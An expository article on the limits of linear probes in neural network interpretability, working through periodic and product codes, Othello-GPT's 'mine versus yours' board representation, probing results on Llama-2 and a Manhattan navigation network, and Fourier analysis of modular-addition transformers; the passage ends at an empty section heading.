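# Limits of linear probes for detecting transformed representations in neural networks

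## What a linear probe can and cannot read

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to test whether a weighted sum of that activity gives some property of the input, such as the latitude of a city, the part of speech of a word, or the last digit of a number. It is a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. A high score shows that a weighted sum is enough to recover the property. A low score is harder to interpret, because the network may lack the property or may represent it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

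### Activations, probes and targets

Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The list that one layer computes for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word that a language model takes in as a unit), is called an *activation*. In Meta's Llama-2 language models, an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model. Geometrically, it is a point in a space with that many dimensions.

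A *probe* is a small model that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a property the investigator has chosen. Training adjusts only the probe, not the network. The *target* is the quantity the probe has to predict, in the exact form the investigator gives it. For example, the last digit of a number can be represented as a number from 0 to 9, as one of ten classes, or as a point on a circle, and the same activations can yield a different score for each form.

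When the target is a number, the linear probe is a linear regression:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the coordinates of the activation, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The investigator chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on one part of the data and scores the probe on another. The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. With thousands of coordinates, a regression can fit noise, so investigators often add a penalty on large weights, which makes it a ridge regression. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude from Llama-2's activations. They minimised ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where each row of A is one activation, Y holds the latitudes and longitudes,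 W holds the weights and λ sets the penalty's strength.

When the target is one of K classes, the probe computes one weighted sum per class and picks the class with the highest:

s_k = w_k · h + b_k

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

The second line, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The border between two classes therefore lies where their weighted sums are equal, so it is always flat, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. With only two classes, there is a single flat border. A *linear probe* is any probe whose scores are weighted sums of the activations plus a constant.

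Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a softmax classifier to every layer of an image network and trained each one to predict the image's class. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first of sixteen blocks to 31% after the last.

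The probes improve with depth even though, by the data processing inequality, no layer can hold more information about the picture's class than the layer before it. They measure how easily a weighted sum can read the class, rather than how much information the layer holds. Alain and Bengio illustrate this difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the danger in time. They also tested a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, where the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights. Those layers could add no information, but they made the digits easier to read with a weighted sum.

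### The assumption that activations mirror the property

A *code* is the rule that maps values of a property to activations. Much linear probing assumes a code in which equal changes in the property always move the activation by the same amount in the same direction. If the property is a single number, its activations then lie on a straight line. If it is two numbers, such as latitude and longitude, they lie on a plane, and a weighted sum of the activation's components recovers each number.

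Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, write a strong version of this as

f(x) = W z(x) + μ + ε(x)

where f(x) is the activation for input x, z(x) is the list of properties after rescaling, W is a fixed matrix, μ is a constant and ε is a remainder uncorrelated with z. The smaller the remainder is relative to the part that follows z, the closer the activations come to a flat copy of the properties.

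The best-known evidence for such a sheet comes from geography. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 the names of 39,585 places and trained a linear probe to predict their latitude and longitude. On places it had not seen, the probe reached an R² of 0.911 with the largest model. An *MLP probe*, a small neural network (theirs had one hidden layer of 256 units), reached only 0.926. They took the small gap as strong evidence that the model represents space linearly, or at least that space is linearly decodable.

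A probe can predict a place's coordinates accurately even if the network has no map, a problem the researchers raised themselves. Suppose the network stores only a separate yes-or-no signal for each country. A probe can multiply each signal by the coordinates of that country's centre and add up the results, which puts every place at the centre of its country. The probe would score well, but the map would be in the probe rather than the network. To test for this, the researchers held out whole countries from the probe's training data. Their measure of error, on which random guessing scores 0.5, rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for the largest model. The probe tended to put the held-out countries in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position. The researchers called this weak evidence for a real map, which seems right.

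Later work makes the geographical result look like weaker evidence of a map. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the activations with static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that record which words occur near each other, and still predicted the coordinates of the same places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Llama-2 does better, but mostly at getting the country right. The smallest Llama-2 model had scored only 0.219 for places within New York City. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reproduced that result, with a score of 0.218, and concluded that scores of this size cannot distinguish a spatial model of the city from cues in the wording of the names.

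A linear probe can score perfectly even when the representation is a curved surface. Kutluozen and colleagues compared trained and untrained simulated networks whose inputs came from points on a square. Once the untrained networks had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered the two coordinates almost perfectly. But when the researchers reversed the regression and predicted the activations from the coordinates, R² levelled off near 0.2, because a flat copy of the square could not account for most of the variation in the activations. A plot showed that the points lay on a saddle-shaped surface.

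If the activations mirror the property with little noise, a linear probe with enough data will succeed, but its success does not prove that they mirror it. If a probe fails despite enough data and a sound fit, that is evidence against mirroring, but it does not settle whether the activations encode the property at all. A *transformed code* is one that encodes the property but from which no weighted sum can recover it in the form the investigator chose as the target.

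### A worked example: a hundred integers on a circle

Take the integers from 0 to 99 and let the activation for n be the pair

(cos 2πn/10, sin 2πn/10)

This is a *periodic code*. As n grows, the activation moves around a circle, returning to its starting point every ten steps. The numbers 7, 17, 27, ..., 97 all sit at the same point. They form a *residue class*, the set of all integers that leave the same remainder when divided by a period T, which here is 10. The hundred integers occupy ten evenly spaced points, with ten integers at each.

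There is no noise in this example, and the best possible linear probe for each target follows from the geometry.

| Target | Best linear result | What the code determines |
|---|---|---|
| n itself, as a number | R² = 0.006 | only the last digit of n |
| Last digit, as a number from 0 to 9 | R² = 0.63 | the target, fully |
| Last digit, as one of ten classes | 100% correct | the target, fully |
| Whether the last digit is below 5 | 100% correct | the target, fully |
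| Whether n is odd or even | 60% correct | the target, fully |

A linear probe for the number itself reaches an R² of only 0.006, mostly because the code discards the tens digit and only partly because the code is curved. The numbers 7, 17, and so on up to 97 share one point, so the best guess there is their average, 52. In general, the best guess is 45 plus the last digit. These guesses have a variance of 8.25, against 833.25 for the integers from 0 to 99, so no probe of any kind could exceed an R² of 0.0099. The linear probe falls about a third short of that limit because the last digit climbs from 0 to 9 and then drops back to 0, and a single wave can only partly fit this sawtooth. The second row of the table stops at 0.63 for the same reason.

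On a circle of period 100, each of the same integers has its own point, so the code determines n completely. A linear regression that predicts n from this code still reaches an R² of only 0.61, entirely because of the code's shape. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the code lacks information about n or holds it in a form that a linear probe can't fully read.

**The last digit as a class.** For each digit k, give the probe the weights (cos 2πk/10, sin 2πk/10) and no constant. The score of class k for the integer n works out as

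s_k = cos(2π(n − k)/10)

which equals 1 for the correct digit and at most 0.81 for any other, so the correct digit always wins. It may seem surprising that ten classes fit into two dimensions. The condition for this, as Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, explain, concerns the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take round the weight vectors. Without constants, a class can never win if its weight vector lies inside the hull of the others. On a circle every point is a corner, so every class can win.

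An even ring is the best arrangement in the plane by one natural standard, which is to keep every class as far as possible from the convex hull of the others. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies such arrangements on a sphere. This distance shrinks quickly as points are added, from 0.19 with ten points on a unit circle to 0.002 with a hundred. A little noise would then be enough to cause errors in a linear probe that reads every class correctly without noise.

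A linear probe that classifies digits as odd or even makes one straight cut, which divides the ring into two arcs. Odd and even digits alternate around the ring, so an arc can hold at most one more of one kind than of the other. The best cut classifies six of the ten digits correctly, for instance by labelling 0 even and the rest odd. This gives 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

According to *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), the weight vector of a linear probe approximates the difference between the average activation of its class and the average of the others. On this circle, the even digits and the odd digits both average to the centre, so the difference is zero and gives the probe no direction. A linear regression with a target of +1 for even digits and −1 for odd digits has an R² of exactly 0.

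And yet the last digit settles whether a number is odd or even. Write x for the first coordinate of the activation. The expression

16x⁵ − 20x³ + 5x

equals +1 at every even digit and −1 at every odd one. The investigator could also take the ten-class probe, which is linear and never errs, and look up its answer in a list of even digits. The lookup is the step that a weighted sum cannot take. The fourth row of the table makes a useful comparison here. Whether the last digit is below 5 is likewise a yes-or-no question about the same digit, but the digits from 0 to 4 are neighbours on the ring, and one cut separates them from the others.

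Whether a linear probe fails depends on both the code and the target, so describing a code as "linear" or "nonlinear" is incomplete without naming the target. Changing the target may allow a probe to succeed even if the network stays the same.

### Distance, products and the choice of target

Circles are only one way to defeat a weighted sum. Two smaller codes do it with one or two coordinates.

Suppose a *distance code* sets h to 0 when a property is absent and to +1 or −1, equally often, when it is present. No single threshold on h separates 0 from both +1 and −1, but a threshold on h² separates them perfectly.

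In a *product code*, the activation is a pair (a, b), where a and b are each independently +1 or −1, and the target is their product. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, although a single multiplication computes the target.

The second pattern has a well-known counterpart in a trained network. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe OthelloGPT, a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to tell white stones from black, accuracy was between 62% and 75%, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear code. Accuracy rose to 99% when they instead trained the probes to tell the stones of the player to move from the opponent's. A stone's colour is the product of two signals, whose stone it is and which colour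 is to move, and the activations encoded the first signal linearly.

Davies and Khakzar (2024) warn in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that nobody can know in advance which properties a model represents. An investigator always probes for a human description of a property, and the network may have learned a different one.

### Three meanings of "frequency"

In the literature on periodic codes, *frequency* has three meanings that are easy to confuse. They differ in which variable changes as one counts the repetitions.

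The first is frequency across the values of a property. Line up the activations for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and see how often a coordinate goes through its cycle. On the circle above it does so once every ten integers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) uses the word in this sense. It examines the vectors that language models assign to the integers from 0 to 999 and finds peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. (Such a peak does not guarantee that a linear probe can tell the residue classes apart, a complication that belongs to the Fourier analysis of real networks.)

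Frequency across token positions is a separate measure of how quickly a coordinate changes from the first token of a single text to the last. A coordinate that tracks the text's topic changes slowly and has a low frequency, while one that flips at every token has the highest possible frequency.

The third meaning applies to images, where frequency is measured across the picture. Broad shading from left to right has a low spatial frequency, and fine stripes have a high one.

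A code can be periodic in one of these senses and not in the others. For example, if a network gives a number the same activation wherever it appears in a sentence, the code may repeat every ten integers without repeating regularly along the text. A spectrum computed over positions will then not show the ten-integer period. In some experiments, the network receives samples of a wave and the probe has to predict the wave's frequency, which does not imply that the code is periodic.

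### Present, linearly readable, used

Three claims about a property need separate evidence.

A property is *present* in the activations if some function of them, however complicated, predicts it better than one could without them. It is *linearly readable* if a weighted sum of the activations is enough to predict it. The network *uses* it if the network's output depends on the part of the activations that encodes it. On the circle of period 10, the tens digit is absent, the last digit is present and linearly readable as a class, and the distinction between odd and even is present but not linearly readable. This example has no later layers or output, so it cannot show whether any property is used.

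Real measurements show the same separation between the first two claims. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) studies networks that make predictions from a table of examples supplied with each query, and it probes them for the frequency of a wave. In TabPFN, a trained network of this type, a linear probe reaches an R² of 0.993. In one control comparison, the linear probe falls to 0.18 but an MLP probe still scores at least 0.99, so the frequency is present there too. According to the paper, training arranges the frequency information so that a weighted sum can recover it.

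A more flexible probe comes closer to testing whether information is present, but a sufficiently flexible one can do the computation itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) makes the general objection that if the probe can approximate any function, a positive result may come from the probe's own power and not from the representation under study. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) likewise treats the restriction to simple functions as what keeps probing from becoming trivial. Control tasks, which train a probe on random labels, are one way to measure the danger. A linear probe's positive results are credible largely because it can only compute linear functions, which also keeps it from detecting transformed codes.

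Lee and colleagues propose that anyone claiming a property is linearly readable should specify the model, layer, property and data, and set an error tolerance in advance. The property is then linearly represented if some W and b exist for which the average error of W h + b stays within the tolerance. A probe that scores 60% at telling odd numbers from even ones fails any demanding tolerance, but that result applies only to the layer, target and numbers tested.

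No probe can show that a network uses the information the probe decodes, because a probe only observes. Gurnee and Tegmark say of their own map that being able to decode latitude from Llama-2 does not imply that the model uses it. Evidence of use comes from an *intervention*, in which the investigator changes the activations inside the running network and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

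A network can also use information that a linear probe cannot read. As Davies and Khakzar note, a classifier has to make its classes linearly separable in its final layer, where a weighted sum produces the answer. Earlier layers don't have to do this, because the nonlinear layers after them can closely approximate a square, a product or a fifth-degree polynomial. A network could therefore use the circle to determine correctly every time whether a number is even, while a linear probe on the same activations never exceeded 60% accuracy.

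## Running a linear probe and interpreting a poor score

The geometry of the ten-point circle explained the 60% score. Someone who probes a trained network gets a score without knowing the geometry behind it. How much they can infer from the score depends on the target, the data split, the baseline, and whether a more flexible probe does better.

### Setting up the test

A badly chosen target can lower the score even when the activations encode the property well. For example, cities at 179° east and 179° west are two degrees of longitude apart, but a regression that minimises squared error treats them as 358 degrees apart. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) met this problem in *More than Correlation* when they probed two fairly small language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, for the coordinates of cities. They kept the linear probe but trained it to minimise the distance over the globe between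 predicted and true locations. The GPT-Neo probe trained with squared error had mixed up the cities of China and Japan in shapeless blobs. Training on distance over the globe separated the countries and made the outlines of China and the United States faintly visible.

The split between training and test data determines what a good score can mean. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, it predicts the next turn. The predicted turns are legal 99% of the time, but the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the network's output was a tangle, and they concluded that the network was far from having learned Manhattan's street map.

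Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations for each intersection, fitted a ridge regression from these averages to latitude and longitude on 80% of the intersections, and tested it on the other 20%. R² was 0.988 for both coordinates. If they had held out rides instead of intersections, the probe could have partly memorised each intersection's location. Even so, the test is easier than Gurnee and Tegmark's, which held out countries, because a randomly chosen intersection usually has close neighbours in the training set. Averaging also removes much of the variation between rides.

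The baseline is the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. In the Manhattan case it reached an R² of 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, probably because rides through neighbouring intersections tend to share starting points and destinations, and random weights preserve much of the input, as random-feature theory explains. The network needed no training to reach an R² of about 0.5, a score that might pass for a rough map if an investigator reported it alone. Training cut the unexplained share of the variance from about half to about 1%.

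The last step is to train an MLP probe on the same activations, with the same target and split. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* gives the usual interpretation: a high linear score indicates a linear code, and a large gap between the two probes indicates a nonlinear one. In its experiment on Llama-3.2, linear probes matched nonlinear ones at identifying the spatial relation in sentences such as "The cup is above the table." This is weak evidence about how the model represents space, since the sentence contains the word "above" and a probe that detected only that word would score just as well. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' MLP probes consistently beat their linear ones in both models, and by more in GPT-Neo.

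An MLP probe may outperform a linear probe simply because it is more flexible. Running both probes on the untrained network gives a baseline for the gap between their scores. If the gap is large on the trained network and small on the untrained one, flexibility alone does not explain it.

### Five explanations of a poor score

| Explanation | What points to it |
|---|---|
| The activations lack the information | MLP probes also do no better than on an untrained network, at every layer and for every form of the target |
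| Too little data | The probe scores far higher on training data than on test data, and the test score keeps rising as the investigator adds examples |
| Wrong target | A related target gives a high linear score, or separate linear probes succeed on subsets of the data |
| Transformed code | An MLP probe beats the linear one on the trained network but hardly at all on the untrained one, and no natural change of target closes the gap |
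| Interference between features that share dimensions | Wrong answers tend to be those whose directions lie close to the right one, and errors increase as the signal weakens |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Absence is the hardest to establish, because a probe that hasn't been tried might still find the information. Too little data can also make information seem absent. An MLP probe usually has many more weights to fit than a linear one, so on a small dataset it may do no better even when the information is encoded nonlinearly.

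Interference needs some explanation. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap, an arrangement that researchers call *superposition*. Suppose the activation is a·u_i plus noise, where u_i is a direction of length 1 that stands for intersection i and a is the strength of the signal. A probe that measures the activation along the direction of another intersection, j, gets

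u_j · h = a cos θ_ij + noise

where θ_ij is the angle between the two directions. In the Manhattan network, about 4,500 intersections share a space in which 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variance. The cosine between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages 0.67. The closest wrong answer therefore gets about two thirds of the right answer's score, and the right answer wins only while the noise stays smaller than the remaining third.

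On ordinary rides that margin is enough. Beckmann and colleagues identified the current intersection correctly 99.7% of the time by finding the nearest average activation, and 98.1% of the time with a trained linear probe. But long rides that are still far from their destination are rare in the training data, and on these the signal weakens and the noise grows. A wrong intersection can then have the highest score, and the network may predict an illegal turn. When the researchers added the correct intersection's direction to the activations after every move, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

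The code was linear throughout, and even on these harder rides a readout of the current intersection was right 99% of the time. The interference would show up in the errors rather than in the average score. In this network, intersections have similar directions mainly when they allow the same turns, and to a lesser extent when they are close on the map. Mild confusion between intersections therefore tends to produce a legal turn from the wrong place.

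### Othello-GPT: a nonlinear code that became linear

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line, so it can change the colour of discs far away. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the original Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of squares played and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorised games, the researchers trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error on test games was still 0.02%.

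They then probed the activations for the state of the board. The probe classified each square as black, white or empty. The ranges below cover the eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe's error | MLP probe's error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

Researchers would usually interpret these results as clear evidence of a nonlinear code. The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The MLP probe did much better on the trained networks but gained almost nothing on the untrained one, so its flexibility could not explain the result.

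Li and colleagues strengthened the case with interventions. They adjusted the activations step by step until the MLP probe classified one square differently, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the adjustment and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. For boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The researchers concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

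A rough calculation shows that the linear probe recovered little more than which squares were empty, and that it failed almost entirely on colour. On average over a full game, about 30 of the 64 squares are empty. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether its name appears in the list of moves, which a weighted sum can determine. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 27% of squares. The linear probe's error was close to that on the untrained network and only a few percentage points lower on the trained networks.

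Nanda found the explanation by looking at single neurons. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes noticing that some neurons fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the same squares with the colours reversed on even-numbered moves. He then trained one linear probe on positions where Black was to move and another on positions where White was. Both were nearly perfect, and the weights of one were nearly the negative of the other's.

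The network had stored whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of the disc's colour. This suits its task because the rules treat the two players alike. If every disc changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's.

For a disc on a given square, let c be +1 if it is black and −1 if it is white. Let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then

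m = c × p and c = m × p

Suppose the network stores m along a direction u, so that the activation contains m·u. A probe that measures the activation along u gives the disc's colour when Black is to move and the opposite colour when White is to move. A linear probe has to use the same weights in both cases. If the discs on a square belong to the player to move about half the time, discs of each colour lie at +u in about half the positions and at −u in the rest. The averages for the two colours then coincide, as they did for odd and even digits on the circle, and the probe has no direction that separates them. It doesn't help if the activation also contains p, because m and p then form a product code.

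An MLP probe can compute the product with two hidden units, since

m × p = |m + p| − 1

and each hidden unit can supply one half of the absolute value. Nanda suspects that the original MLP probe learned something like this. If so, the network supplied the two factors and the probe did the multiplication. Changing the target from c to m moves the multiplication into the labels, where the investigator can do it in advance, because the move number determines who is to play.

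Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained a single linear probe on all moves, with "mine", "yours" and "empty" as the classes. Changing the target this way raised accuracy from at most 75% to 99%. On 1,000 held-out games, the new probe was already right for 90.9% of squares at the first layer. The MLP probe for black and white reached 98.7%. The original study's random split could put successive positions from one game in both the training and test sets, which makes a test easier, but the MLP probe's score stayed high on whole unseen games.

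The interventions also became simpler. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the older method. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found linear information about the board even in Othello models with one layer and one attention head.

Nanda reports that Chris Olah, a prominent interpretability researcher, had predicted that the MLP probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello papers, had thought the representation was truly nonlinear. The untrained baseline and the interventions showed that the board information was real and that the network used it, but they could not settle this disagreement because they would have given the same results on either view. Splitting the data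 by whose turn it was showed which variables the network had stored. Investigators can use the same test whenever they suspect that a second variable reverses the sign of a code.

Nanda and colleagues doubt that there is always one right target for a probe. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. This could be called a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, and the second description is more natural because Newton's law uses squared distance. The natural description depends on the computation that uses the quantity, and the investigator may not know that computation yet.

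Even with the right target, the probes became less accurate towards the end of the game, when few squares are empty and simpler cues may be enough to find a legal move. The researchers could not tell whether the network had stopped computing the whole board because this was no longer necessary, or relied on simpler cues because the whole board was too hard to compute.

### Why linear codes are common

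The Othello result makes it reasonable to suspect the probe's target before concluding that a network's code is nonlinear. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that also supports this. It starts from the fact that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes information through linear maps at several points. The last of these, the unembedding, uses weighted sums to turn the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

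Suppose that a property f reaches the output through such a map W. There is then a fixed list of weights φ such that

φᵀ W h(c) = g(f(c))

for every context c, where h(c) is the activation and g assigns a number to each value of the property. Write w for Wᵀφ. The left side is then w · h(c), a weighted sum of the activation with the same weights in every context. Two contexts that require the same output must agree along w and can differ only at right angles to it. The paper concludes that the information about f has to lie in a subspace that is the same for all contexts.

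The conclusion follows from the premise, but the theorem applies only to properties that a weighted sum can already recover, and it doesn't establish that any particular property is one of them. A network could keep the colour of an Othello disc as a product in every layer and never pass it through a linear map. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit. They note that features which act through nonlinear steps, such as the matching of queries and keys in attention, may not follow the pattern. There is still pressure towards linear codes in the final layer, which Davies and Khakzar also note.

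To test what happens without that pressure, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where the answer is one of 97 remainders, with an MLP in place of its linear output layer. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations without letting the probe's errors influence the network. In some runs, the MLP output was right about 95% of the time and the linear probe about 20% of the time. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time, so the probe recovered some information about the answer, but far less than the activations contained. In other runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, the network arranged the numbers on circles and the linear probe succeeded too.

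This is good evidence that a network can hold an answer almost completely in a form that a linear probe mostly misses. It also suggests that training alone does not guarantee a linear code, contrary to what one might expect from a rival explanation based on gradient descent and the training objective. It is weaker evidence about the middle layers of a normal language model, where the pressure from the output is only indirect.

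The paper's evidence from language models is more mixed. If the output layer favours fixed directions, the activation for the word "France" should work, without training, as a probe for phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama-3-8B, such probes identified the right country out of five 83% of the time, but the right emotion out of six only 52% of the time. Both figures come from the best attention head in the model, and picking the best of many heads raises the score.

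### A map that a linear probe reads poorly

In the Manhattan network, the output suggested a broken map and a linear probe found a good one. A network that predicts the orbits of planets gives the opposite result. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 20 billion tokens, and it predicted positions accurately but showed no sign of having learned the law of gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in how the network represents space. Its input divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own vector of 768 numbers, which start random and are adjusted in training. A linear probe that predicts a bin's position from its vector reaches an R² of about 0.86.

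Liu and colleagues call the probe's R² of 0.86 poor, although it is not far below the 0.911 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported as evidence of a world map. The scale of the task explains why. The bins cover 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so with 14% of the variance unexplained, the typical error is about 11 units, or roughly 750 bins. When the researchers used the probe's predictions to plot a circular orbit, it broke up into four clouds. A map this coarse is of little use for computing gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two bodies.

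The probe measures whether the vectors of neighbouring bins line up along a direction, so a poor score does not show that the vectors lack information about position. Each bin has its own vector, and as long as no two are identical, a lookup table could recover every position exactly. A curved arrangement could also preserve the order of the bins, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored nonlinearly. The score also applies only to the input vectors, and later layers could build a better map from them.

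Their other experiments make insufficient training a more likely explanation than a hidden curve. On a simpler task, predicting points along sine waves, they varied the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V, and found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^1.33

Doubling the data cuts the unexplained share by a little more than half, and doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained share by about 2.5. With many bins, each one appears too rarely for training to learn its vector well. In a larger test with 7,000 bins, adding data helped less and less, but reducing the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

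Here, "too little data" refers to the network's training data, so giving the probe more examples would not fix the problem. The sine-wave result makes a curved map in the planetary network less likely but does not rule it out. A direct check would be to train an MLP probe on some of the bins and test it on the others. If it placed the held-out bins much more accurately than the linear probe did, the vectors would have an order that the linear probe had missed.

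## Finding periodic codes with Fourier analysis

A probe tests for a target the investigator has already chosen, and in Othello-GPT the first choice was wrong. Fourier analysis requires less guesswork because it measures every period at once. The investigator still has to know which property to vary, but does not need to know the period at which the activations repeat.

### The method

Suppose the property is a whole number n from 0 to N − 1.

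1. Collect one activation e(n) for each number. In a language model the simplest choice is the *token embedding*, the fixed vector that the model looks up for a token before its first layer.
2. Take one coordinate and line up its N values in order. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites this series as a sum of waves. Repeat for every coordinate.
3. At each frequency, square the size of the wave and add up the squares across coordinates. The total is the *power* at that frequency.
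4. Look for frequencies whose power stands well above that of their neighbours. These are the *Fourier spikes*.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

F_ν = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), for ν = 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, (N−1)/N

power at ν = ‖F_ν‖²

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, and a frequency ν corresponds to a period of 1/ν. The frequencies ν and 1 − ν always have equal power, so plots usually show only half of the frequencies.

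For the hundred integers on a circle of period 10, the power is 50 at both ν = 1/10 and its mirror image 9/10, and zero at all other frequencies. The linear regression for n did not reveal this periodicity.

A spike at period 10 does not by itself imply a circle. Suppose the network has ten coordinates, one for each last digit, and sets the correct one to 1 and the others to 0. The power is then 10 at every multiple of 1/10, which corresponds to periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Apart from the constant part at ν = 0, any code that depends only on the last digit has all its power at these multiples, called the *harmonics* of period 10. A spike at period 2 may therefore come from a code for the last digit rather than a separate code for odd and even.

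The method requires values with a natural order and even spacing. If the period doesn't divide N, the power spreads over neighbouring frequencies, as it does for period 3 among a thousand numbers. An embedding that grows with n has a lot of power at low frequencies, which falls off smoothly as the frequency rises, so high power at one frequency is weak evidence of a periodic code unless it exceeds the power at neighbouring frequencies. Summing over the coordinates makes the result independent of how the network spreads the code over its neurons, but it discards the directions in which the waves lie.

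### Networks that add by rotation

The method became well known through small networks trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap round like hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon fitted those pairs perfectly but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

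The Fourier transform of the trained embeddings had noticeable power at only six of 56 frequencies, and the later layers used five of them. These five are k/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each k, the embedding places the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/113. Because 113 is prime, all 113 numbers have separate points on each circle.

The network then adds the angles of the two inputs a and b:

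cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

For each possible answer c, the output layer computes

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder. For a given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, so this last step is a weighted sum.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score 1 and the nearest wrong answer 0.998. The five frequencies make this margin much wider. If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is far from it on others.

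A linear probe can read cos w(a+b) only after the network has multiplied the sines and cosines of a and b together. Before that, the activations hold them separately, and a linear regression from them to cos w(a+b), over all pairs, has an R² of exactly 0 because the target consists of products, as in the product code.

Besides finding the spikes, Nanda and colleagues showed that ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, account for almost all of the map from the hidden units to the output. Along these directions, the predicted waves in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the hidden units. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

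When they then removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the predictions got much worse. Removing everything else improved the predictions and cut the loss, the error measure used in training, by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the hidden units made the network do worse than uniform guessing. This evidence is unusually complete because it covers whether the periodic code is present, what form it takes and whether the network uses it.

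This periodic code also comes from modular addition, a task with a built-in period. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the work to other mathematical operations and describes Fourier transforms as specific to modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that the solution recurs on the same task in a very different kind of network, an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. Its periodic features combine through the same identities.

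### Periods of 2, 5 and 10 in language models

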